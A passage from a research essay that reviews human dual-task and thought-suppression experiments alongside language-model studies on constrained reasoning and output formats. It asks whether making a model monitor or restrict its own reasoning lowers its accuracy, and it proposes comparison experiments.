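Naming the concept also affects the main result, because a probe should be able to find a concept that the prompt has just named. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore forbade a description instead, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The average score in Llama was then 0.55, compared with 0.14 when the concept was absent and 0.77 when the model had to include it. The model was therefore representing the meaning of the prohibition, not just a word. But it had to understand the description to know what to avoid, so the result doesn't show that the rule interfered with its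 work.

They also tested whether the forbidden concept influenced the model's writing, by scoring how similar in meaning each response was to the concept.

| Instruction | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|
| None | 0.275 |
| Do not mention the concept | 0.284 |
| Do not mention an unrelated concept | 0.299 |
| Include the concept | 0.395 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati emphasise that when the model was told not to mention white bears, its text was slightly closer to that concept than when it was given no instruction. But its text was closer still when it was told not to mention flowers. Part of the difference may therefore come from being given any prohibition, and the one against white bears seems to have kept the text further from them than the one against flowers did.

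### Telling a model to think of something else

Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a test closer to the original white bear experiment because it asked models to control what they thought about, not just what they wrote. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models copied out a sentence under instructions either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it.

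The researchers had already found a direction in each model's activity that corresponded to the word. They then measured how closely the activity pointed in that direction while the model was writing, using

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

where a is the model's activity and b is the direction for the word. The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For a baseline, the researchers made the same measurement for other words that had nothing to do with the instruction.

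Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, so the models had some control over their internal activity. But most models still represented the word above the baseline when told not to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had fallen to the baseline by the last layer, just before the model chose its next token, while in the older Claude 3 models it had not. A model can therefore keep a word out of what it writes while still representing it in the layers where it does much of its processing.

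Statements that only mentioned the target word, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference between positive and negative versions, or none, so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to the word "don't". However, any prompt that contains the target word might leave some representation of it, so the activity above the baseline doesn't have to come from a process that watches for the word.

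### The missing comparison

These three experiments measured whether a concept stayed likely or active, not whether suppressing it made the model worse at anything else. Copying a sentence and describing the Arctic are also too easy to show much loss in performance. Even on the overlap view, an active representation of aquariums may not affect the model's work on a geometry proof.

An experimenter could compare watching for a thought with keeping it out by giving a model the same hard problems under four conditions. In the first, the prompt would contain only the problem. In the second, it would also mention the sensitive subject, with no instruction about it. In the third, the experimenter would tell the model to flag the subject whenever it came up in its reasoning, and in the fourth, to keep the subject out. The prompts should be equally long and have the same token limit, and the experimenter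 should count the tokens used for flags separately. The difference in performance between the second and third conditions would show how much watching lowers performance, and the difference between the third and fourth would show how much further keeping the subject out lowers it.

The experiment wouldn't need to train the model to avoid the subject, so it wouldn't carry the risks of penalising a model's thoughts during training.

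The problems would also have to be solvable without the forbidden content. If a chemistry question can only be answered by considering a toxic compound, a model that follows the rule will get it wrong because it has left out necessary information, however little effort the rule takes.

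## Whether practice and training remove the cost

Most experiments on doing two things at once test beginners. People usually get better at combining tasks when they practise them together, so monitoring their own thoughts may impair their performance much more at first than after a month of practice.

The rival explanations predict different effects of practice. If there is a fixed central bottleneck, practice can shorten the time each task spends in it, but two tasks that need it at the same moment will still delay each other. If the tasks interfere because they share representations, practice could remove the interference entirely, since a learner can slowly develop separate representations for each task. If people hold back out of caution, they may stop once they trust themselves to do both tasks. If a language model loses accuracy because its training examples were unlike its own reasoning,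 training it on examples that resemble its reasoning should prevent the loss.

The human studies of long practice used ordinary second tasks. Nobody in them had to monitor their own reasoning.

### Reading while taking dictation

Spelke, Hirst and Neisser (1976), in *Skills of divided attention*, had two students, Diane and John, read short stories while writing down unrelated words that an experimenter dictated at about ten a minute. They practised for 29 one-hour sessions over six weeks. At first they read far more slowly than usual, but by about the fourth week they were close to their normal speed. In the seventh week, the researchers compared their reading with and without dictation, using stories by the same author.

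| | Reading alone | Reading while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Diane, words per minute | 329 | 331 |
| John, words per minute | 491 | 477 |
| Diane, questions answered correctly | 99% | 99% |
| John, questions answered correctly | 96% | 86% |

John seemed to understand less when he wrote while reading, but the averages come from only six stories in each condition. In a stricter test some weeks later, he recalled 90% of the ideas in a passage when he wrote while reading it, and 88% when he only read.

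Diane and John had learned to write the dictated words while hardly noticing what they meant. They once wrote down 20 words for means of transport in a row, such as "trolley", "tractor" and "subway", without realising that the words were related. Spelke and colleagues then asked them to watch for runs of related words and report them. This task is closer to monitoring one's own reasoning than plain dictation is, although the students were watching someone else's words rather than their own thoughts.

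In the first session, Diane's reading speed fell again, to 252 words a minute, and John answered only 42% of the comprehension questions correctly. Both recovered within three sessions, did worse again when the task resumed five weeks later, and recovered again. They learned to spot nearly every run of words from one category, but Diane still missed 27 of the 69 sentences hidden in the lists, and John missed 14 of 55. Two people who did the same watching task without reading did slightly better, so some of the remaining errors may have come from the watching itself.

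A defender of the bottleneck could argue that at ten words a minute, a reader has six seconds for each word and could fit the writing into brief gaps, especially in a story, where much of the text is predictable. Hirst, Spelke and colleagues (1980), in *Dividing Attention Without Alternation or Automaticity*, tested this by training some students on stories and others on encyclopedia articles, which are harder to predict. The seven students who finished the training needed 35 to 50 one-hour sessions to read as well while writing as they did when only reading. When they switched to the other kind of text, six kept the skill immediately, and the seventh, Mary, needed eight more days of practice.

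In the tests that followed training, five of the seven participants read slightly faster while writing than when only reading. Don slowed the most, from 329 words a minute to 297. Hirst and colleagues did not count this 10% drop as a reliable difference, but with only five days of tests, they could easily have missed a small slowdown.

Copying whole sentences was much harder to learn. Two people in a preliminary experiment tried for 21 weeks and never read normally while doing it. Another student gave up after 77 sessions, having made little progress even with strings of three unrelated words. Mary learned to copy five-word sentences with no measurable loss in her reading, but only after 114 sessions. She and another successful student copied real sentences more accurately than random words and recognised what the sentences implied, so they weren't just writing down sounds.

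Spelke and colleagues concluded that "there are no obvious, general limits to attentional skills". That conclusion is too strong, given the failures. The failures also matter for self-monitoring, because checking what one's reasoning means is more like understanding sentences than copying single words.

### Two quick choices at once

Reading and writing take so long that a short delay could go unnoticed. *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001) therefore used tasks that take less than a second. Students saw a circle in one of three positions and, at the same moment, heard a low, medium or high tone. They pressed the key that matched the circle's position and said "one", "two" or "three" to identify the tone. The researchers told them to treat the tasks as equally important and paid them for fast, correct answers.

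In the first session that combined the tasks, the students were 46 milliseconds slower at the keypress and 121 milliseconds slower at the spoken answer than when they did one task at a time. By the fifth session, after 2,064 trials of each task, the differences were 4 and 11 milliseconds, and neither was statistically significant.

The bottleneck model can produce the same result. In its notation, A is the time needed to perceive a stimulus and B the time needed to choose a response. When both stimuli arrive together,

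delay to the second task = A1 + B1 − A2

or zero if that is negative. With the stage times used earlier (100 milliseconds to perceive and 200 to choose), the delay is 200 milliseconds. Suppose practice cuts the choice in the first task to 50 milliseconds. The delay falls to 50. If the second stimulus also takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive than the first, the delay disappears, although the person still can't make two choices at once. Researchers call this a latent bottleneck, because it is still there but the two tasks no longer need it at the same time.

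This could well have happened with the circles and tones. The students pressed the key after about 280 milliseconds and spoke after about 450, so they may have finished choosing the key before they needed to choose a word. Schumacher and colleagues tried to rule this out by scrambling the rule that linked positions to fingers, which made the two tasks take equally long. After six sessions, doing both tasks together slowed five of 11 new students by an average of only 14 milliseconds. It slowed two others by about 50 milliseconds and the remaining four by 171.

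Schumacher and colleagues attribute these differences to strategy, with some people running the two tasks together and others cautiously finishing one before starting the next. They brought the first group of students back and told them always to answer the tone before the circle. The delay returned when the circle closely followed the tone, and errors on the circle task rose from 2.6% at the longest gap to 12% at the shortest. So instructions alone can make practised people do the tasks one at a time, which fits their explanation. But the students who still slowed down a lot when combining the tasks were also slower at each task alone, so they may have learned less.

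### Whether the bottleneck is gone or hidden

Later research has cast doubt on the near-zero costs. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004), a direct reply to *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing*, reports two experiments designed to remove features that could have hidden the interference. Both found a statistically significant cost.

In *Effects of extensive dual-task practice on processing stages in simultaneous choice tasks*, Strobach, Liepelt and colleagues (2013) looked for the stage that practice speeds up. They trained people on a visual and an auditory task together, then changed the tasks in ways that affected perceiving, choosing or responding. Practice mainly made the choice faster, as the latent bottleneck account requires. In a more recent study, Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach gave people up to 12 days of practice. According to a university press release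 (Leonhardt, 2026, *Psychology*), the tasks still didn't run fully in parallel, and very small changes to them made people slower and less accurate again.

Schubert, Kübler and Strobach (2024), in *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, cite work by Ruthruff and colleagues both as evidence that practice shortens stages and as evidence that some people get past the bottleneck. In Ruthruff, Hazeltine and Remington's *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?*, participants took a test with varying gaps between the stimuli after practice. A cost remained in all four experiments, but none showed signs of a bottleneck. The researchers concluded that practice can eliminate the bottleneck, and that the remaining cost may come from competition between the codes the two tasks use, which is close to the overlap view.

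If there is a latent bottleneck, practice might shorten each check of one's own reasoning but never completely remove the delay it causes. The students with the circles and tones could learn a fixed rhythm in which one choice always finished before the other began. Someone checking their own reasoning can't rely on such a rhythm, because a thought that needs checking can come at any time, including in the middle of a hard deduction.

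### Whether the skill carries over to new tasks

Practice would be more useful if it taught people to combine tasks in general, and Schubert and colleagues propose that it partly does. On their account, a beginner loads the rules for one task into working memory, finishes that task, and then loads the rules for the other. With practice, people learn to load both sets of rules at the start, so they can switch faster.

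This predicts that people must practise the tasks together. In most of the experiments that Schubert and colleagues review, people who had practised the tasks together outperformed people who had practised each one separately. They kept the advantage when a new visual or auditory task replaced one of the old ones, and in one study even when both tasks were new. But when the tasks were difficult, practising them together gave no advantage, even on the practised pair. Schubert and colleagues think this is because two difficult sets of rules don't fit in working memory together.

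Diane and John's skill was narrower. In the last week of the study, they took dictation while reading aloud, and then while repeating speech they heard. Writing interfered with both, though less as they practised. Reading aloud while taking dictation is essentially the pair of tasks that people in Shaffer's experiment could barely do. Months of practice at taking dictation while reading silently hadn't separated the representations those two tasks share.

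If self-monitoring works the same way, solving puzzles and checking finished text as separate exercises would be a poor substitute for practising both together. Real problems are also harder than pressing keys, so someone who learned to monitor their reasoning on one kind of problem might have to learn again on another.

### When attention disrupts a practised skill

Practice may also make a skill easier to disrupt. According to *Chapter 5* of an online psychology textbook, paying attention to an automated skill can make it break down, a failure psychologists call choking. A beginner at golf has to think about every part of a putt, but an expert who does so may miss. If reasoning is like putting, self-monitoring could harm experts more than novices.

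*Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro et al., 2011) separated the pressure of being watched from the pressure to win. People learned to sort images into two categories. For some, a simple rule defined the categories, and they could find it by testing one idea after another in working memory. For others, the categories depended on a combination of features that people learn through repetition but can't easily put into words. The researchers filmed some participants for others to watch, and offered a different group money for themselves and a partner if they did well.

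People looking for a rule did worse when they had a chance to win money, and people learning by repetition did worse when they were filmed. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that worry about the outcome occupies working memory, while being watched makes people attend to steps that run better without attention.

The result resembles the evidence on thinking aloud, which seemed to interfere with some sudden insights but not with problems people solve step by step. It suggests that self-monitoring should do little harm to deliberate reasoning and more to what a reasoner does by trained intuition, such as seeing at a glance which method will work. But the experiment supports this explanation of choking only indirectly, because nobody asked the people on camera to monitor themselves, and they were learning something new rather than using an old skill.

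### Training a model to control the form of its reasoning

Further training is a language model's nearest equivalent to the practice Diane and John did between sessions, since a model can't practise between conversations. Developers can train it directly on prompts that restrict its reasoning.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first measured how well reasoning models follow such restrictions without special training. It paired each of 300 problems in maths, science and common sense with an instruction about the form of the reasoning: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use the data format JSON, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. Because these instructions restrict the model's own reasoning, they come closer to self-monitoring than most second tasks do. But they concern only the form of the reasoning, and a model might write in French,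 for example, without checking anything.

Six open models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to reasoning written in the final response. No model reasoned entirely in capitals or in JSON when told to. The models also followed instructions less often on the sets of problems they found harder, even after Kwon and colleagues controlled for the length of the reasoning. This is consistent with a capacity limit, but with only five sets of problems, something else about the hard sets could be responsible.

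Kwon and colleagues told models when their reasoning had violated the instruction and let them try again. This feedback raised compliance by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but every model still followed the instruction less than 45% of the time.

They then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, on examples of reasoning that followed the instructions.

| Training | Instructions obeyed | Problems solved |
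|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 77% |
| 238 examples | 27% | 73% |
| 715 more examples | 44% | 68% |

The model followed instructions four times as often, and its accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. The first drop of 4 points is about 12 problems out of 300 and could be chance, but the full 9-point drop is less likely to be.

Kwon and colleagues think the model overfitted, learning the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of general ability, because the practice questions differed from the test problems. The way they made the examples may have added to this. They had GPT-4o rewrite some of the reasoning to fit the required language or length, so the model was learning from text unlike its own. For the word limits, they also cut the rewritten reasoning off at the limit, which might teach a model to stop reasoning too early.

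But the model also followed the instructions more often after training, which may itself have lowered its accuracy. Before training, it didn't follow most of the instructions, so they could do little to lower its accuracy. Testing the trained model on the same problems with no instruction would separate the lasting loss of accuracy caused by training from the temporary loss caused by following an instruction, but Kwon and colleagues don't report that test.

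### Reasoning in one language

The Chinese company DeepSeek met a similar trade-off when it trained its reasoning model R1, which it released in January 2025. During reinforcement learning the model tended to mix languages in its chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore added a second reward:

total reward = reward for a correct answer + share of words in the target language

A correct solution written entirely in the target language would score higher than an equally correct one that switched languages halfway. DeepSeek reported that the reward for staying in the target language slightly lowered the model's performance, but kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read.

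In the ReasonIF tests, R1 was the only model that always reasoned in the language it was told to use, and its training is a likely reason. But it never followed the instructions to use capitals or JSON, so learning to control the language of its reasoning doesn't seem to have taught it to control the form in general. Practice similarly didn't carry over in the human experiments with difficult tasks.

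Researchers have also trained models to reason in the user's language, partly so that the user can check the reasoning. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that models often fell back on English, and that using the prompt to force them to reason in the user's language made their answers less accurate. Training on only 100 examples made the models reason in the user's language more often, but some of the loss in accuracy remained.

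*Think Natively* (2025) had better results with reinforcement learning. It rewarded the model for giving the right answer, using the right language, and reasoning in that language consistently with its own reasoning in English. The trained models kept to the user's language almost every time and became more accurate on multilingual maths tests. A model can therefore improve while it learns to obey a restriction on its reasoning. But the restriction may still have limited the gains, because the same training also taught the model to solve the problems. A model trained equally long with no language reward might have improved more.

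All of this concerns the choice of language, which may need no monitoring once a model has started a sentence in Hindi or French. Models also learn from far more text in English than in most other languages, so part of the loss probably comes from weaker skills in those languages, and following a safety rule would not cause that part.

### Which kind of training holds up under constraints

How a model learned to reason may help it cope with constraints, even if it never practised with them. Qi and colleagues compared three groups of Qwen2.5 models on their maths problems with self-evident constraints. Developers had fine-tuned the first group on direct answers and the second on long chains of thought from a stronger model, and had trained the third in maths by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning models tended to have good accuracy and, when constraints were added, to fail few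 of the problems they had solved without them. The models fine-tuned on long chains of thought were also good at maths, but they failed more of these problems.

One possible reason is that a model trained by reinforcement learning practises on its own attempts, whereas a model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning learns to imitate it. An unusual prompt may make the fine-tuned model depart from the reasoning it learned. This would fit the safety training results, in which examples unlike a model's own writing often did the most harm. The reinforcement learning models had also practised maths specifically, so the main task may have been easier for them and left more capacity for following the constraints.

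Qi and colleagues call their observations preliminary without explaining why, but the description is justified because they compared models that other organisations had already released. These models differ in training data and length of training as well as training method. A controlled comparison would train copies of one model by each method on the same problems.

The comparison also covers only maths, but Qi and colleagues' main results look very different for programming. The table shows the share of successes that models of three sizes kept when the constraints were added.

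| Parameters | Maths, direct answers | Maths, long reasoning | Programming, direct answers | Programming, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 80.5% | 51.2% | 86.4% |
| 14 billion | 90.3% | 88.8% | 42.8% | 81.7% |
| 32 billion | 92.8% | 92.2% | 55.9% | 92.1% |

In maths, the models fine-tuned on long reasoning did worse than the direct-answer models, though by less than a point at the largest size. In programming, they did far better at every size. They may have used their reasoning to satisfy the constraints without breaking the program, for example by leaving a required function name unchanged. Fine-tuning on long reasoning therefore doesn't make models more fragile in general.

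## Whether the cost shrinks as models grow

Models also improve as they get bigger, even without training to handle constraints. On the capacity view, a larger model should have more capacity left over for monitoring, so the performance loss should shrink. The overlap view gives less reason to expect this, because the largest networks in Feng and colleagues' simulations could usefully run only about three times as many tasks at once as the smallest.

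The evidence on model size comes from studies of second tasks, added constraints, answer formats and safety training. None of these studies required models to monitor their own reasoning throughout a problem.

### People with more working memory

The nearest human comparison is between people with large and small working memories. A large working memory usually protects reasoning, and in De Neys's experiment, remembering dots seemed to do the least harm to the students with the most working memory.

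Beilock and Carr (2005), in *When High-Powered People Fail*, found that pressure hurt the performance of only people with large working memories, and only on the most demanding maths problems. The students judged whether statements such as "34 ≡ 18 (mod 4)" were true, in this case by subtracting 18 from 34 and checking whether 4 divides the result evenly. Live Science's *Smart People Choke Under Pressure* reports that 93 students took a 24-problem test, and that those with more working memory did substantially better. After the researchers offered a team reward for improvement and told the students that maths professors were evaluating them, those with more working memory did no better than the rest.

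Beilock and Carr think pressure acts like a second task, because worrying uses working memory that the maths needs. Pressure is not itself a second task or a self-monitoring constraint.

Beilock and DeCaro (2007), in *From Poor Performance to Success Under Stress*, repeated the test with 92 students and asked how they had solved some of the problems. Working memory and accuracy correlated at 0.39 without pressure and −0.10 with it, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. The students' reports suggest that the correlation disappeared because pressure changed how some of them solved the problems. Without pressure, those with more working memory were more likely to do the full calculation. Under pressure, they were no more likely to do it than anyone else, and used shortcuts such as assuming that a statement containing only even numbers is true. That shortcut works for the example above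 but fails for 52 ≡ 16 (mod 8). Students with less working memory already relied more on shortcuts, so they had less accuracy to lose.

The same switch can be an advantage. *The Benefits and Perils of Attentional Control* (DeCaro and Beilock, 2010) describes another of their experiments, in which people worked out how to measure an amount of water with three jugs. Those with more working memory tended to keep using a long formula after a short one had become available, but under pressure they used the short one more often.

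*Choking under pressure and working memory capacity* (Gimmig, Huguet and colleagues, 2006) reported the same pattern on a test of abstract reasoning. In *Striving for Excellence Sometimes Hinders High Achievers*, students with large working memories did worse at arithmetic when they were trying to outperform others. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, describes a later study in which pressure harmed performance only in people with both a large working memory and poor control of their attention. But an online version of the maths test, which people took by themselves, did not produce the effect.

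Wang and Shah (2014), in *The effect of pressure on high- and low-working-memory students*, suggest that which students do worse under pressure depends on the type of problem. They had 53 Chinese schoolchildren add three-digit numbers in their heads and choose between two answers that differed by one digit. On most problems, a child who had worked out only some of the digits could still often choose correctly, but on others a carry was easy to miss, and incomplete working led to the wrong answer.

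| Accuracy without pressure → with pressure | Less working memory | More working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete working often helps | 70.7% → 76.2% | 83.6% → 77.4% |
| Incomplete working misleads | 76.5% → 70.4% | 82.3% → 85.4% |

Pressure removed the advantage of a large working memory in the first row of the table and increased it in the second. The second result is weak because the change in the gap between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The pressure always came on the second day, so practice probably raised some of the scores. Still, the table shows how a shortcut can make weaker solvers look resilient. Wang and Shah also cite an experiment in which anxiety did more harm to people with less working memory when they had to do two tasks at once, which gave them less opportunity to use shortcuts. Self-monitoring is more like doing two tasks at once than like taking an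 exam.

### Size and safety training

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that training with human feedback made small models worse at a wide range of language tasks, but that models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

Later results don't support a rule that large models are safe from such losses. One of Huang and colleagues' models, with 32 billion parameters, lost about half its reasoning accuracy, while Sun and colleagues' smaller models, trained by a different method, lost almost nothing on average. However, Fu and colleagues' smallest model lost far more in maths than their two largest.

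Bai and colleagues mostly tested general language skills, while the later experiments tested long chains of reasoning, so both sets of results could be correct. But the later results suggest that the training method matters at least as much as size. The later experiments also didn't measure whether a large model loses less performance than a small one when it monitors its reasoning as it works.

### Second tasks in three sizes of model

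Three of the models Gupta and colleagues tested belong to the same family, Qwen3, which allows a more direct comparison. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost when given a second task.

| Main task | Second task | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts | Arithmetic | −9.5 | −3.5 | −1.0 |
| Chains of facts | Counting | −4.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
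| Maths | Arithmetic | −9.0 | −5.0 | −9.0 |
| Maths | Counting | −6.0 | −3.0 | −11.0 |
| Analogies | Arithmetic | −10.5 | +1.0 | −9.0 |
| Analogies | Counting | +5.0 | −1.0 | −11.0 |

The loss on chains of facts shrinks steadily as models grow. The maths results show no sign that size helped, and counting hurt the largest model most. Each figure comes from 200 problems, so differences of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance.

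The chains may have been too easy to show a loss in the largest model (a ceiling effect), which solved 99% of them with no second task. A model that can solve much harder chains can lose a lot of its ability before it gets an easy one wrong.

The analogies have the opposite problem, since the two smaller models solved only 37.5% and 36% of them with no second task. The prompt listed three possible rules, so a model that picked one at random would get about a third right. These models may have solved few analogies except by luck, which would leave little room for their scores to fall, much like the people who were already using shortcuts. The largest model solved 63%, so its score had more room to fall. Guessing can't explain everything, though, since arithmetic still lowered the smallest model's score by 10.5 points.

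Model size made a much clearer difference when the prompt contained clutter. When Gupta and colleagues surrounded a maths problem with 49 irrelevant ones, the smallest model lost 16.5 points, the middle one 10.5 and the largest 1.5. Larger models in this family seem to be better at ignoring irrelevant material, but not at doing extra work alongside maths, which is what a safety rule that applies to every step requires.

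### Added constraints in five sizes of model

Qi and colleagues tested self-evident constraints on a wider range of model sizes. The table gives the percentage of successes that the Qwen2.5 models kept with the constraints added.

| Parameters | Maths | Questions combining facts | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 65.3 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| 7 billion | 86.5 | 58.4 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
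| 14 billion | 90.3 | 70.6 | 42.8 | 67.9 |
| 32 billion | 92.8 | 76.4 | 55.9 | 75.0 |
| 72 billion | 90.9 | 80.1 | 64.2 | 78.4 |

The average rises with every step in model size, but no single task improves at every step. In maths, most of the improvement comes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In programming, the models get worse as they grow to 14 billion parameters, and the largest does only slightly better than the smallest.

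Each model faced only the problems it had already solved, so these percentages come from different sets of problems. The smallest model had solved 33% of the maths problems and the largest 74.5%, so the largest faced many that were too hard for the smallest. This makes the benefit of size look smaller than it is. Luck makes it look larger, because a weak model's few successes probably include a larger share of lucky ones, which it would lose after any change to the prompt. Compared with the control of reworded maths problems, the 7-billion model lost 6.2 points under the constraints and the 14-billion one lost 2.9, so some benefit of size remains.

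A small model may also avoid some of the performance loss by ignoring the constraints. On a standard test of following instructions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model followed 53.8% of the instructions and the largest followed 90.8%. If the same was true here, the larger models kept more of their successes while following more of the constraints.

Models of different sizes also differ in how their developers trained them. The four 32-billion-parameter models in the comparison, from Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek and GLM, kept an average of 64.9% to 82.3% of their successes when constraints were added. That 17-point range is wider than the difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Larger models did keep more of their successes in other families, however. Llama 3.1 kept 70.8% with 8 billion parameters and 77.7% with 70 billion, and across three DeepSeek models the share rose from 75.1%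 at 7 billion to 82.3% at 32 billion. Size therefore probably helps with added constraints, but a developer can't predict a model's loss from its size alone.

### A cost that moves to harder problems

When a larger model loses less on the same problems, monitoring may have become easier for it, or the problems may have become too easy to show the loss. A simple formula from the theory of exams shows the difference:

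chance of solving a problem = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a problem has an even chance of solving it. Suppose a smaller model has an ability of 2, a larger one has an ability of 6, and monitoring lowers each by 1.

| Accuracy without monitoring → with monitoring | Problems of difficulty 2 | Problems of difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 50% → 27% | 2% → 1% |
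| Larger model | 98% → 95% | 50% → 27% |

Monitoring lowers the larger model's ability as much as the smaller one's, even though the loss on the easier problems falls from 23 points to 3. The larger model has the 23-point loss on harder problems, which the smaller model could hardly ever solve. The loss would disappear only if monitoring stopped lowering the larger model's ability, and tests on easy problems can't show whether that has happened.

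### Spare capacity and answer formats

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a similar pattern explains why models often reason worse when they have to write in a strict format. In Fan's view, a format harms reasoning only when the problem leaves the model little spare capacity. Earlier researchers had described such formats as a tax on reasoning.

Fan gave four models 100 competition maths problems, using three different prompts. The first told the model only to think step by step. The second required it to write its reasoning in JSON, with labelled fields for the known information, its approach, each step with a check, and the answer. The third required the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the longer instructions.

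| Accuracy (%) | Step by step | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not given | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On easy school maths, using JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. On the hard problems, lighter formats reduced accuracy less. GPT-4o mini scored 58% with a single field for its reasoning, 47% with a field for each step and 36% with the full set of fields. Both results are consistent with the capacity view.

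The prose condition is the closest of the three to self-monitoring, since the model had to check each step as it went. Fan attributes the loss in that condition to the longer prompt. But checking may have caused some of the loss, which was almost zero for Sonnet and 8 or 9 points for the two smaller models.

The token limit, rather than a shortage of mental capacity, explains Haiku's collapse under JSON. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens, and Haiku hit that limit in 49% of its JSON answers. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's accuracy recovered to 84%, only 4.7 points below its normal score. Haiku needs many more tokens than Sonnet to solve the same problem (a median of 665 against 94), so a wordy format pushed it to the limit. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for Fan's capacity explanation, because it never reached the limit and a higher one barely helped.

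Sonnet's lack of a performance loss is also less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later reran the full JSON format, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, but those might also have affected Sonnet's scores in the other conditions, which stayed the same. If the later scores are right, Sonnet, the strongest of the four models, lost about 30 points.

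Fan estimates each model's capacity from its accuracy on other hard tests, because it would be circular to infer spare capacity only from how well a model coped with the format. Across 16 combinations of model and test, models with lower estimates tended to lose more performance. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.50, and only just reached statistical significance.

### Whether the strongest models still lose accuracy

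Fan mainly disputes the conclusion of Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick that most closed models, whose weights are private, lose little or no performance to format demands. Fan argues that these models seemed unaffected only because the tests were too easy for them, and gave Claude Opus 4.7 harder problems to show this.

| Test | Problems | Wrong only with JSON | Wrong only without JSON | Net loss (points) |
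|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME) | 133 | 10 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 198 | 17 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Maths from Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 41 | 40 | 0.2 |

Neither of the first two losses is statistically significant alone. They are significant together, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. When Opus could think privately before it answered, its JSON score on the competition maths rose from 91.0% to 94.7%, so some of the loss may come from having to reason inside the format.

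The tests also don't fit the theory well. Opus solved 96% of the competition problems without JSON, so most were well within its ability, and Fan advises that formats are safe when a model scores above 90%. If the loss moves to harder problems, it should appear on Humanity's Last Exam, but there was almost none. Fan says these problems were too hard for Opus to have anything to lose, yet it solved 28.8% of them, or about 144 problems. Perhaps there was little loss because the exam mixes problems Opus finds easy with problems it can't solve, and has few in between.

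Dai and Fan's counting test avoids this difficulty because it starts from each model's own limit. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than any that Fan tested, still lost about a third of its count when the pointer chain was added. So a strong model can lose a good deal of performance when it works at its limit, at least with that pair of tasks.

Opus 4.7 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and Qi et al. and Gupta et al. tested even older models. To find out whether self-monitoring hurts performance less as models grow, an experimenter could give each model a separate set of problems, each of which it solves about half the time, and then add the same safety rule for every model. If old and new models lost equally many points, the loss would only have shifted to harder problems. If the newer models lost fewer points, monitoring itself would have become easier for them.

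## Whether checking afterwards or by a second system avoids the cost

A person solving the puzzle about the five neighbours could finish it before checking their notes for thoughts about food. If reasoning and checking interfere only when done at the same time, as in the bottleneck model, doing them in turn should restore accuracy, and the only drawback should be the extra time. The overlap view predicts much the same, except that some activity from the reasoning would carry over into the start of the check. On the training view, checking afterwards shouldn't help, because the damage is in the model's weights. On the caution view, whether it helps depends on whether solvers know that a check is coming, since they might hold back if they do.

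Most tests so far concern answer formats such as JSON. A model can follow a format without inspecting its reasoning, so a format isn't a self-monitoring constraint. But a format is easy to postpone until after the reasoning, which makes it convenient for testing whether it matters when a constraint is applied.

### The dispute over answer formats

The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that strict formats made models reason worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of school maths problems in plain text and 75% when the prompt simply asked for JSON, but only 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. On another task, a special JSON setting made the same model put its answer before its reasoning every time, so it answered without working anything out. When models answered in plain language and converted the answer afterwards, most did about as well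 as with no required format.

Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts weren't comparable, since one told the model to use a tool without naming the tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt, whose company makes software for structured output, reran three of the tasks with better prompts and found slightly higher accuracy with a strict format on all three. On one task, though, both figures in the main comparison come from prompts that asked for JSON. They show that forcing the model to produce valid JSON did no harm, but they don't show whether asking for JSON did. A plain-language prompt scored lower than both, but its wording was also different.

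### Asking for a format and enforcing it

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Ten models were given problems in maths, science and logic and asked to answer in one of four formats. In some runs the prompt only requested the format, while in others software also blocked any token that would have broken the format.

All six open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) lost accuracy on average. With the request alone, the losses ranged from 0.9 points for OLMo 3.1 32B to 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Among four closed models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, while GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 1 to 3 points. Those three therefore seem to avoid the loss, although Fan found signs of one in Claude Opus 4.7 on harder problems.

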